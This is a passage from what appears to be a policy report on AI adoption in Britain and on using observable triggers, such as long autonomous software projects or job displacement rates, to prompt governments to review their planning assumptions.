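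Adoption was much further behind. British government figures for 2026 show that a quarter of firms used AI, and that fewer than a third of the staff at those firms did. If those firms were of average size, under about 8% of all employees used AI. The true share may be higher, because large firms are probably more likely to use it. There was little solid evidence that AI had caused the slowdown in entry-level hiring in Britain, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues saw no effect yet in overall economic statistics.

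So far, Kapoor and colleagues' account fits the economy better. But its hardest test would be AI systems that could manage their own introduction, and firms have not yet had those. The share of experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, also rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

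### Triggers for changing a plan

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to attach observable triggers to their assumptions. For example, if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, decision-makers would have reason to revise scenarios in which AGI is far away. Another trigger is AI systems doing more than half of AI research.

RAND's 2026 review also warns against "trip wires", thresholds that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. It is hard to know in advance what crossing a threshold will mean or how best to respond. A trigger works better as a commitment to review an assumption by a certain date.

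The capability trigger in the table comes from the review. The other two are illustrations based on the review's advice to track how deeply firms adopt AI and how many workers it displaces.

| Stage | Assumption | Trigger | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI cannot carry out long projects alone | AI completes a software project of several weeks without help | Scenarios in which AGI is decades away |
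| Deployment | Most firms make little use of AI | Half of British firms use AI in everyday work | Plans that allow many years for adoption |
| Societal transformation | Office workers displaced by AI soon find other jobs | Fewer than 60% find work within a year | Retraining courses that lead to office jobs |

Each trigger needs an exact definition. Suppose "several weeks" means 80 hours of skilled human work and AI must succeed 80% of the time. Starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours, task length would have to double about 4.7 times. At the 2019 to 2024 pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach the trigger in early 2029, and at the more recent pace of four months, around the end of 2027. If 50% success were enough, the starting point would be at least 16 hours and the date would fall in 2027 at either pace.

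The three triggers also call for different kinds of preparation. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so governments need to test models before release. They can wait for evidence from the labour market before expanding support for displaced workers, but Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years to legislate and set up. A government that starts this work only when the third trigger is reached will be too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.
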